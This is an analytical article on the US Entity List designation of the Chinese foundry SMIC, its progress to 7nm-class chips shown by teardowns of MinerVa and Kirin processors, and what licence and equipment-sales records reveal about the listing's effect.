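# SMIC on the US Entity List and its progress to 7nm chips

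## What the December 2020 listing said and what it was meant to stop

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Its bigger rivals are TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung's foundry business in South Korea. On 18 December 2020 the US government added SMIC to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties. Suppliers need a licence to send listed parties items covered by US export rules. The government said it would normally refuse licences for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres (nm) and below. By July 2021 SMIC was shipping a chip that analysts later classed as 7nm, and people still disagree about whether the listing worked.

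SMIC's revenue has since grown to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% of it from customers in China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*).

### Process nodes and lithography

A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Foundries label the generations 28nm, 14nm, 7nm and so on, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The label once matched a length on the transistor but no longer matches any measured dimension, so one company's 7nm process can differ a good deal from another's. A rule that sets its threshold at "10 nanometers" therefore relies on foundries' labels.

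In 2020 much of SMIC's income came from far older technology. The 55nm and 65nm nodes brought in 25.8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter (Che, *Beijing’s biggest chip-making champion SMIC faces uncertain future after US blacklisting*). SMIC's most advanced lines made FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin. In its report for 2020, SMIC gave its installed FinFET capacity as 15,000 wafers (foundries normally count this by the month). The first FinFET generation, 14nm, was in mass production. The second had entered risk production, the trial runs a foundry makes before fully qualifying a process. SMIC called this process N+1, and two days after the listing the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2020) was already calling it a 7nm node.

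Foundries print the patterns of a chip with light, in a step called lithography. A machine projects the pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. How close together the lines can lie depends mainly on the wavelength:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. k₁ accounts for everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

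Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography uses 193nm light and a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. The smallest possible pitch is then about 71nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5nm light and, with an NA of 0.33, has a minimum pitch of roughly 20nm. Working processes use pitches somewhat larger than these minimums.

The finest layers of a 7nm chip have pitches well under 71nm. A foundry without EUV can still make them by multi-patterning, which builds up one layer in several steps. It can print every second line and then print the missing ones in the gaps. It can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film, remove the line, and use the two remaining walls of film as a pattern twice as dense. TSMC made its first 7nm chips with DUV machines alone, so EUV is very helpful at 7nm but not physically necessary.

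Each added step in multi-patterning takes time and increases the risk of misaligned layers. Multi-patterning also requires more machines to deposit, etch and inspect thin films. Three of the five main makers of chip equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American and specialise in these machines. The other two are Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and none has gone to China for chip production.

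### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls and keeps the Entity List. Suppliers may still sell to a listed company if BIS grants them a licence.

A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The committee can add an entry by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or change one.

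The requirement for SMIC covers every item subject to the US export regulations, which means American goods, software and technology, and some foreign-made products with American content or origins. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) noted that it includes even the catch-all class of items that carry no specific control. Another firm, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, explained that it applies whenever the listed company is the buyer, intermediary, recipient or end user, even if the company never handles the goods.

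How much a listing hurts therefore depends on how BIS handles license applications, and each entry states a review policy. Under case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, according to Faegre Drinker, BIS is likely to refuse unless the applicant makes a strong case that the sale will not harm national security.

### The terms for SMIC

BIS listed SMIC and ten related companies, including its units in Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen and its Shanghai subsidiary, SMIC South. BIS had written to American suppliers in September 2020 to say that some exports to SMIC needed a licence, and the listing extended that requirement to all exports.

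BIS justified the listing by citing China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, the state policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. It also cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex", but the notice contains none of that evidence. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) reports that a Commerce official, on a call with reporters, cited "hard evidence" that SMIC's clients were using its chips to support the Chinese military. The official added that several months of talks with SMIC had produced no solution. SMIC denied any military business.

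Under the review policy, BIS would apply a presumption of denial to items "uniquely required" for production at 10nm and below, "including extreme ultraviolet technology", and would review everything else case by case.

BIS added 77 parties to the list that day, and most faced stricter terms than SMIC. Sixty received a presumption of denial for every item. Four more, including the drone maker DJI, received the same presumption with an exception for items needed against infectious disease, and two fell under the policy for nuclear end uses. Only the eleven SMIC companies had terms that depended on the level of technology. Hogan Lovells' client note *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China* opens with this contrast.

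The government was trying to limit how far SMIC's technology could advance while leaving its older business alone. In the U.S. Commerce Department's press release, then-Secretary Wilbur Ross said the restrictions should keep China from using American technology, through SMIC, to reach "indigenous advanced technology levels" in support of its military. American toolmakers could still apply to supply SMIC's older production lines, with a fair chance of approval.

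The word "uniquely" greatly narrowed the strict tier. On a plain reading, an etching machine that a foundry can use at both 28nm and 7nm is not uniquely required for 7nm, so an application to sell it goes to case-by-case review. EUV machines clearly met the test, but SMIC had no way of getting one anyway. Officials and critics disputed how much else met it, and the licence records are relevant to that dispute.

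### What officials and SMIC expected

Commerce officials presented the rule as a precaution, "a forward-looking technology redline". On a call reported by Export Compliance Daily, one official said SMIC was "primarily producing at higher, older legacy technology nodes" and did not yet have the technology for lower ones. The official said SMIC "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach "production levels" at 10nm and below.

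The official claimed that nobody in SMIC's position could produce at 10nm and below without American machines, which was plausible given how much multi-patterning depends on deposition, etching and inspection. The official also implied that the rule would keep those machines from SMIC. If SMIC reached 10nm or below with American tools that it already owned, or that BIS licensed as general-purpose equipment, the official would have been right about the machines, but the rule would still have failed. To tell whether a 7nm chip from SMIC refutes the prediction, one has to know which tools made the chip and when SMIC got them. The official also spoke of "production levels", so a small run of chips is a weaker counterexample than steady volume production.

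SMIC was closer to the 10nm limit than the official's description suggests. SMIC reported that its second FinFET generation was in risk production during 2020, so it was already running trials of a process that others were calling 7nm. Within weeks of the listing, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) noted that SMIC could keep importing American technology for nodes above 10nm and might "already possess and use a good deal of" the technology that the rule targeted, which would weaken the rule's effect.

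In a filing to the Shanghai stock exchange on 20 December 2020, SMIC said it expected a "major adverse impact" on research and development at 10nm and below, in the wording of Bloomberg's *SMIC Sees Impact on Advanced Chip Research From U.S. Blacklist*. CGTN reported that the company also expected harm to the building of production capacity at those nodes. SMIC foresaw no material effect on its operations or finances in the short term. Zhang (2020), in *SMIC’s Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist...*, reported that analysts at Cinda Securities in Beijing expected SMIC's advanced development to stop altogether.

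By February 2021 the company sounded less sure about the short term. Its finance chief, Gao Yonggang, said limits on buying American items brought "risks and uncertainties" to its forecasts for the year, and its Hong Kong shares fell 10.3% in a day, as Yicai Global's *SMIC Shares Sink as Chipmaker Says Question Mark Hangs Over Earnings Outlook* (2021) reported. These statements are decent evidence of what SMIC feared but poor evidence of the listing's effects, since a company in talks with the US government had reasons both to calm its investors and to stress the damage.

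### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 BIS added controls that covered all of China rather than only named companies. They applied to factories making advanced memory, or logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below with FinFETs or similar transistors. Anyone supplying an item subject to the US regulations needs a licence if they know it will be used to develop or produce chips at such a factory. The word "uniquely" does not appear in that test. The threshold also rose from 10nm to include SMIC's 14nm generation, which the 2020 terms had left to case-by-case review. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to more equipment, including some older DUV immersion machines when they were bound for advanced factories.

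SMIC's own entry kept its 2020 wording for almost four years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) reversed the old terms with effect from 2 December 2024, so that the bureau would normally refuse licences for nearly everything, with case-by-case review as the exception.

| Company | Review policy from December 2020 | Review policy from December 2024 |
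|---|---|---|
| SMIC (parent) | Presumption of denial for items uniquely required at 10nm and below; case-by-case for the rest | Presumption of denial for all items; case-by-case only for equipment for 200mm wafers going to a 200mm factory |
| SMIC Beijing, SMIC North, SMIC South | Same as parent | Presumption of denial for all items |
| Seven other related companies | Same as parent | Presumption of denial, with the case-by-case exceptions of the China-wide rule |
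| SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai) | Not on the list | Presumption of denial for all items |

Foundries use 200mm wafers, an older and smaller format, for mature chips, so the exception for the parent company does not help with leading-edge chips.

BIS also attached a "Footnote 5" to the parent, to SMIC Beijing, SMIC North and SMIC South, and to the newly listed research company. The footnote extends the licence requirement to certain equipment made outside the United States with American technology or components, and exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024. The December 2024 rewrite appears to be the latest change to SMIC's own terms, but BIS has kept adding other chip controls. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers Chinese customers' remote use of advanced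 chips in data centres abroad, exports of such chips to more countries, and the checks that foundries and packaging companies must pass when they handle chips for designers BIS has not approved.

The research company's late addition to the list points to a weakness in listing companies by name. The company had SMIC in its name, but the listing did not cover it for four years because it was a separate legal entity. BIS said it added the company because it had "acquired or attempted to acquire U.S. tools or components", and there was a risk that these would support advanced production at the factories of listed companies.

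BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, which automatically extends a listing to any company at least half owned by listed parties. The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, a SMIC subsidiary that BIS has not named falls outside the Entity List, although the China-wide controls still apply to any advanced factory it runs.

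## What physical analysis of the chips shows

SMIC has published little about the processes it developed after 14nm. Most of what outsiders know comes from firms that buy chips, cut them open and measure them. The most important here are TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that recently built a teardown laboratory, STEEL, in Oregon.

### How a teardown works

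Analysts buy a product on the open market, take out the chip and remove its packaging. A photograph of the bare chip, or die, shows its size and the layout of its processor cores and memory. They then cut thin cross-sections in two perpendicular directions, one across the transistors' fins and the other across the gates that switch the transistors on and off, and image them under an electron microscope. They use these images to measure the pitch of the fins, gates and metal wires, and the height of the standard cells, the small blocks of circuitry designers use to build a chip.

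They estimate density from those dimensions. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) uses a common formula that averages the densities of two standard circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a larger storage circuit at 40%. The result describes how tightly a process can pack logic, not how many transistors are on the actual chip.

A working chip doesn't show how many other chips on the wafer failed, what the wafer cost or how many wafers the foundry made. It also doesn't identify the machines used to make it. Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, explained on behalf of TechInsights that the firm's analysis reveals structures, materials and dimensions, but that there is "no way to specifically identify" the tools. The STEEL Team and colleagues could distinguish double from quadruple patterning in their images, but not DUV from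 EUV light. No EUV machine has gone to China for chip production, so analysts conclude that SMIC works without EUV.

### The MinerVa chip

In July 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* identified the first known 7nm chip from SMIC. The customer, MinerVa, sells bitcoin mining machines and said production began in July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. The die measures only 19.3mm², and each machine holds 360 chips.

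A mining chip is an easy first product for a new process. It repeats one calculating circuit many times, and its small die is less likely than a large one to be hit by a random defect. Clarke reported in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights also thought the application less sensitive than most to variations in the process. Above all, a miner needs very little memory. Phone processors and AI chips carry large blocks of SRAM, the fast memory built into the die, so a foundry making them has to shrink the SRAM cells as well as the logic. TechInsights called the miner a "low-volume production product" and a possible stepping stone to a true 7nm process with scaled memory cells, in remarks quoted in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (2022).

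People disagreed about whether to call the process 7nm, and the disagreement began before the chip existed. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, dismissed reports of a 7nm process at SMIC as a misreading of the company's comparisons between N+1 and its rivals' 7nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, set out the case on each side.

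Although the process is labelled 7nm, its pitches are those of an older generation. The fins are further apart than in TSMC's 10nm process, and the gate and second metal layer pitches are the same as TSMC's at 10nm. Jones suspected that SMIC had kept the gates wide apart to get acceptable performance, which would suggest it was still struggling with the process.

SMIC packed its cells much more tightly than anyone did at 10nm, which supports the 7nm label. Engineers measure cell height in tracks, the number of metal lines that fit across a cell. SMIC's cells were 6 tracks high, compared with 8.25 for TSMC and 8.75 for Samsung at 10nm. SMIC also used a narrower insulating break between neighbouring cells, a feature TSMC adopted only in its second 7nm generation. Together these gave 89 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to the first 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Jones concluded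 that the process was "7nm class", and TechInsights reached the same view from the dimensions of the cells.

That is the better answer, since customers move to a new node for its density. But the label hardly matters for judging the listing, because the strict tier of SMIC's licence terms covered 10nm and below, and the MinerVa chip is 10nm even on the least generous reading.

TechInsights' early images suggested a "close copy" of TSMC's process. Jones doubted this, because SMIC's pitches were looser than TSMC's and some of its cell design was more advanced. Similar structures aren't enough to determine how SMIC's engineers arrived at them.

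### N+1 or N+2

Sources also differ on which SMIC process made the miner, but N+1 is better supported than N+2. SemiAnalysis called the process N+2 in 2022, and many later accounts repeat that, but the firm's own laboratory called it N+1 in 2026. TechInsights titled one of its reports on the chip "SMIC N+1 7nm vs. Other 7nm Process Technologies" and dates the first commercial N+2 chip to August 2023.

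One document suggests otherwise, a resignation letter that Liang Mong Song, SMIC's co-chief executive and head of advanced development, wrote to the board in December 2020. Zafar reproduced it in translation in *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. Liang wrote that N+1 had entered mass production, and separately listed "7nm technology" as fully developed and due for risk production in April 2021. A customer chip that appeared three months later would fit that second process well. SMIC may simply have changed its internal names for the processes.

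### The Kirin 9000S

Huawei, the Chinese phone maker, began selling its Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023 without describing the processor. Within days, Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported that TechInsights had taken the phone apart and found a 7nm chip made by SMIC, the Kirin 9000S. A second teardown firm, Yole Group, confirmed that the chip differed from Huawei's earlier TSMC-made processor but only "assumed" that SMIC had made it with its N+2 process. No later analysis has contradicted the attribution to SMIC.

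The Kirin 9000s was far harder to make than a bitcoin-mining chip. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as the first process of its kind from a Chinese foundry to support everything a full system-on-chip needs, including embedded SRAM. The chip also includes a 5G modem.

N+2 increased logic density only slightly. The dimensions in the 2026 SemiAnalysis teardown imply about 93 million transistors per square millimetre for N+2, if the cell layouts are otherwise alike, compared with Jones's figure of 89 million for the miner. SMIC had mainly learned to make a large, varied chip with working memory. For Huawei, the chip was a step back in process technology, because TSMC had made its 2020 predecessor, the Kirin 9000, at 5nm.

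Huawei kept using N+2 for two more years. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that the processor in a laptop Huawei launched in May 2025 was made on N+2, not on the new 5nm-class process that had been rumoured. It concluded that SMIC probably could not yet make 5nm-class chips at scale.

### The Kirin 9030

SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in Huawei's Mate 80 phones in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the phones' Kirin 9030 as an N+3 chip and described the process as denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described the same process as "approaching 5nm-class technology", though both phrases are imprecise about how far N+3 is from 5nm.

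The STEEL laboratory published numbers in June 2026. For comparison, it cut open a cheap phone chip made on N6, a late version of TSMC's 7nm technology. N6 uses EUV on several layers (Tom's Hardware, *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*). The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes that the STEEL Team and colleagues gave.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
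|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Cell height | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Lowest metal layer (M0), pitch | about 40nm | 32.5nm | about 40nm |
| Next metal layer (M1), pitch | 42nm | 38nm | 57nm |
| Third metal layer (M2), pitch | 42nm | 40nm | about 40nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

N+3 is 5% denser than N6 entirely because its cells are shorter, at 228 nm rather than 240 nm. SMIC shortened them partly by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, a technique not used in N6.

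N+3 also improved on N+2's memory. The laboratory estimated N+3's dense SRAM cell at 0.026 square micrometres, close to those of Samsung's and TSMC's 7nm-class processes, whereas N+2's cells had been unusually large. SMIC has therefore largely filled the memory gap that TechInsights saw in the miner.

The same teardown supports TechInsights' conclusion about 5nm. The laboratory judged that a hypothetical successor, N+4, with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, would match TSMC's 5nm. N+3's density is about 18% lower. The headline comparison with Intel's newest laptop chips, which have a minimum metal pitch of 36nm, is much less informative, because that pitch applies to one layer of short local wires and Intel's process still packs far more transistors into the same area.

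Density figures also vary by source. Huawei's paper gives about 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), which is 37% above SemiAnalysis's figure for the same chip. Huawei claims 238 million for its successor, the Kirin 9050 Pro of autumn 2026. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, notes that this gain came at the same process node. Huawei stacked two dies and divided their combined transistor count by the area of one. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports an N+3 die bonded to an N+2 die, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the nodes. The newest teardown therefore shows progress in packaging but no new SMIC process.

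The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core does roughly as much work per clock cycle as a 2021 design from Arm, the British company whose cores most phones use. Apple's M1, a 2020 laptop chip, is 57% faster on integer arithmetic at similar power (4.5 watts).

Efficiency is worse. One of Apple's current low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. In graphics, Huawei's chip is 70–79% faster than its N+2 predecessor, but the leading Android chips are still 2.4 to 3.2 times faster than it is.

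These gaps are not a clean measure of SMIC's process, because they also reflect Huawei's designs. The STEEL Team and colleagues blamed both.

### How SMIC prints lines 32.5nm apart

The 71nm limit for a single DUV immersion exposure assumes that k₁ is at its physical minimum. At a k₁ of 0.28, which is slightly easier to achieve, the minimum pitch (2 × k₁ × λ / NA) is 2 × 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 80nm. Doubling the number of lines reduces the pitch to 40nm, and doubling it again reduces the pitch to 20nm.

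Double patterning can therefore just reach TSMC's 40nm layers. It can't produce SMIC's 32.5nm layer, because the machine would have to print lines 65nm apart, which is below its physical limit. Quadrupling starts from lines 130nm apart, which the machine can print comfortably. SMIC's next layer up, at 38nm, is almost at the limit of double patterning, with a printed pitch of 76nm and a k₁ of about 0.27.

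Quadruple patterning of this kind needs only one exposure to set the basic grid:

1. The machine prints temporary lines 130nm apart.
2. The foundry coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Two walls of film remain for each line, on average 65nm apart.
3. The foundry coats the sides of those walls with a second film and removes the first. The walls that remain are 32.5nm apart.
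4. The films wrap around the ends of the lines and form closed loops, so the foundry uses further masks to cut the loops and divide the lines into separate wires.

The difficulty with quadruple patterning is keeping the spacing even. In a simplified case, every final wall and gap should be 16.25nm wide. If the first film is 1nm too thick, some gaps grow to 17.25nm and others shrink to 14.25nm, a difference of 3nm. Engineers call this unevenness pitch walking, and Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* lists lost performance, power efficiency and signal integrity among its effects. The narrow wires in the Kirin 9030's lowest metal layer alternate between widths of 21.5nm and 24nm, which is consistent with quadruple patterning.

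The other problem is alignment, because each cutting mask has to line up with a grid that is already on the wafer. A cut that lands 16nm off target falls halfway to the next wire, and each extra cut adds another chance of a miss. Quadruple patterning does not always need more masks than double patterning, however. A SemiWiki article on patterning at 7nm and 5nm describes a case in which quadruple patterning takes three masks and a double-patterning method takes four, but only if the foundry has mature control over pitch walking. Teardowns examine only chips that passed, so the effect on the share of good chips has to be judged from yield estimates.

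### Does a 7nm chip mean the listing failed?

TechInsights faced this question as soon as it published the MinerVa finding. Abt answered that such development takes years and that SMIC had been working on 7nm for a long time. The dates support this, since SMIC already had N+1 in trial production when it was added to the Entity List, and the MinerVa chip was in production seven months later.

Liang's letter strengthens the case. Online media circulated it and attributed it to him a few days before the listing, according to Bloomberg's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020). The MinerVa chip later appeared on roughly the schedule he gave, which supports his account even though he was defending his record and had good reason to make the work sound finished. Whether the miner's process was N+1 or the "7nm technology" that Liang listed separately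 doesn't matter here, because by his account SMIC had finished developing both before the listing.

SMIC probably also had most of the machines it needed. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that almost all the equipment for SMIC's 14nm process could also make 7nm chips, and SMIC was already producing 14nm chips in volume. The licensing rule did not take away equipment SMIC already had. The MinerVa chip is therefore good evidence that the listing came too late to prevent a first 7nm process, but only weak evidence about its later effects.

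Physical analysis doesn't show that SMIC made the chips without American equipment either. The title of TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* goes well beyond the finding. Its text refers only to restricted access to the most advanced equipment, and by Abt's own account TechInsights could not have identified the tools.

The later chips are much stronger evidence against the officials' forecast than a small mining chip is. The Kirin 9000S came 32 months after the listing and the Kirin 9030 nearly five years after it, and both are large processors in flagship phones. However, physical analysis cannot show when SMIC bought the machines that made the chips.

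SMIC's progress slowed after its first 7nm-class process. TechInsights estimates that SMIC took about two years to get there from 14nm, compared with three years for TSMC from 16nm and five for Samsung from 14nm. SMIC then took more than four years to raise density by about a quarter, from 89 to 113 million transistors per square millimetre. In September 2022, Jones thought SMIC could match the pitches of TSMC's first 7nm process in 2023, but SMIC's gate and M2 pitches reached that level only with N+3, about two years later than that.

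Two other causes explain that delay at least as well as the listing does. SMIC was unable to get an EUV machine even before the listing, and Liang wrote in 2020 that full development of 5nm could begin only once one arrived. The much broader China-wide controls followed in October 2022, a month after Jones made his forecast.

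## What licence and sales records show about SMIC's equipment

Records of export licences and equipment sales are the best public evidence of what SMIC could buy after December 2020. Most became public through US congressional committees, which got them from BIS and the toolmakers.

### How many licences BIS approved

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release licensing data that the Commerce Department had given it in May. BIS approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Herald. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* reports that BIS denied one application and returned 17 without action, which it does when an application has a crucial defect it cannot correct. The approval rate was therefore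 91%. The period starts almost six weeks before the listing, so some approvals may have come under the narrower requirement in BIS's letters of September 2020.

Later figures come from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which published an investigation of the five toolmakers in October 2025. The committee gave counts for two unnamed toolmakers that had applied to supply SMIC and its affiliates.

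| Applicants | Period | Approved | Denied | Returned | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All SMIC suppliers | 9 Nov 2020 – 20 Apr 2021 | 188 | 1 | 17 | not given |
| First toolmaker | Jan 2021 – Dec 2024 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Second toolmaker | Jan 2021 – Sep 2024 | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

Together the two toolmakers won approval for 149 of their 262 applications, or 57%. Excluding pending applications, the rate is 67%.

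The 91% and 67% figures aren't comparable, so the drop doesn't establish that licensing tightened. The first covers all suppliers, while the second covers only two equipment makers, whose products are more sensitive than most. The rules also changed partway through the second period. The Select Committee attributes all of these decisions to the "permissive" policy of 2020, but BIS wrote in 2024 that it was by then also reviewing SMIC applications under the China-wide restrictions on advanced chips. The committee gave no yearly breakdown, so its counts cannot show whether refusals rose after October 2022.

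### What the licences were for

Neither set of records names the goods, but Reuters reported that 121 of the 188 early licences were for non-sensitive items that needed a licence only because SMIC was on the list. The other 67 were for goods presumably sensitive enough to have their own controls. The Select Committee had no item descriptions for the two toolmakers, but it thought the approved equipment was "very likely not" advanced and may have been for older generations of chips.

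The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered its critics in July 2024 in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*. It argued that the value of approved licences is not the value of shipments, because licences generally last four years, applicants estimate in advance how much they hope to sell, and many licences go partly unused. The Commerce Department had said in 2021 that companies use only about half of their licences.

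BIS is clearly right about this, because SMIC cannot have bought anything close to the $42 billion approved for its suppliers in under six months. That amount is more than the $38 billion that all Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers in their 2024 fiscal years, and more than three years of SMIC's revenue at the record pace of late 2026.

BIS also said that licensing lets the government review trade that would otherwise go unexamined. Applications involving listed Chinese companies rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, largely because of the Huawei and SMIC listings. From 2018 to 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 such applications and denied, revoked or returned the rest. It added that exporters know the review policy for each company and mostly apply when they expect approval. Licensing can therefore deter sales even when the approval rate is high, because the data exclude sales that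 suppliers never attempted.

Some of the defence does not apply to SMIC, though. BIS cited office furniture and exercise equipment to show how harmless many licences were, but those examples come from Huawei, which faced an unusually broad rule on foreign-made goods. BIS gave no examples of what it had approved for SMIC. Even when a licensing officer can see a sale of etching machines, the decision to allow it depends on how BIS interprets the phrase "uniquely required".

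### Why few machines are "uniquely required"

A 7nm line uses largely the same kinds of machine as a 28nm line, because multi-patterning mostly repeats ordinary steps. Few of these machines fell under the strict tier of SMIC's terms. The Select Committee calls equipment that serves both old and new generations "node-agnostic". Its examples include ion implanters, etchers, tools for deposition, annealing, cleaning and process control, and older DUV immersion scanners. Together, these tools cover most of the main steps in making a chip.

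The strict tier still covered more than EUV. BIS's China-wide controls now apply to more than three dozen types of tool that, according to the committee, factories use only for advanced chips. But BIS counts 16nm and 14nm chips as advanced, and a tool that a foundry already needs at 14nm isn't unique to 10nm and below, so some of these tools probably wouldn't have met the 2020 test.

This also weakens the committee's reassurance that the licensed equipment was very likely not advanced. A general-purpose etcher sold for a 28nm line would fit that description but could still be useful at 7nm. In Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers warn that Chinese companies could buy equipment for older factories and later move it to advanced ones. The Select Committee raised the same possibility for DUV scanners but did not report that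 it had happened.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

The scanners, which matter most, come from outside the United States. ASML and Tokyo Electron ship mainly from the Netherlands and Japan, and most of their sales need no American licence, even when the buyer is on the Entity List. The Select Committee notes that BIS's December 2024 rule on foreign-made equipment exempts 33 countries, including these two. The Netherlands and Japan have their own China-wide controls on the most advanced tools and some limits on particular customers, but neither requires a licence to sell anything to a listed company, as the United States does.

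In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three best DUV immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. By then the SMIC-made Kirin 9000S was already on sale in Huawei's phones. The older NXT:1980i can also make 7nm chips, but it needed a US licence only when it was going to certain advanced factories, such as SMIC South, which has 7nm lines. Chinese chipmakers could still buy it for other factories, and their orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while their orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales, by number of machines, rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

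These orders came from the whole Chinese industry, and the 1980i is also a normal machine for a 28nm factory, so the surge does not prove that SMIC was stocking up for 7nm. Some toolmakers also told the committee that spending cuts by customers elsewhere in 2023 let them ship backlogged Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022. The figures do show that a 7nm-capable scanner was on sale in China in large numbers four years after the listing, and that a licence requirement tied to particular factories did not stop the trade.

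The records also contradict TechInsights' phrase "without access to western equipment". BIS was approving licences for SMIC's suppliers within months of the listing. From 2022 to 2024, SMIC's Beijing company was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers, and four also had other SMIC companies among their top customers.

Sales records don't show which machines made which chips, but SMIC almost certainly printed its 7nm chips on foreign DUV scanners, without EUV. The Select Committee found in 2025 that China had yet to produce a commercially viable DUV scanner. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that SMIC's 7nm lines widely use ASML's NXT:2000i-class scanners and a scanner from Nikon of Japan.

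### Evidence that listings restrain American sellers

US restrictions seem to have had some effect on American toolmakers' sales. The Select Committee added up sales to "restricted" Chinese companies, meaning those on the Entity List or on either of two other US lists, which concern investment and links to the Chinese military. The combined sales of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to companies already restricted at the time of purchase fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024 ASML sold such companies $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, and the two toolmakers' combined sales to them had more than tripled in two years.

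All of these totals cover every restricted Chinese company. The committee published no dollar figure for SMIC alone.

A footnote in the same report contradicts the 56% figure. It describes American sales to already-restricted companies as "roughly steady", with growth of 16% over the two years. The main text is more believable because its figures are consistent with each other. It also gives these sales as 3.4% of the three companies' worldwide revenue in 2022 and 1.5% in 2024, and if sales fell 56%, those shares imply total revenue of about $52 billion in each year. The footnote may have swapped its two definitions of a restricted company.

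It is harder to say which rule caused the fall, because the China-wide controls of October 2022 arrived during the same period. By then, SMIC had been on the Entity List under lenient terms for almost two years. The drop is therefore good evidence that strict licensing works on American companies, but weaker evidence that SMIC's 2020 listing did.

No American company competes with ASML in lithography, so American toolmakers could not have won most of its $2.98 billion in sales. Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies, so its $1.23 billion is the better measure of what restricted buyers could get elsewhere.

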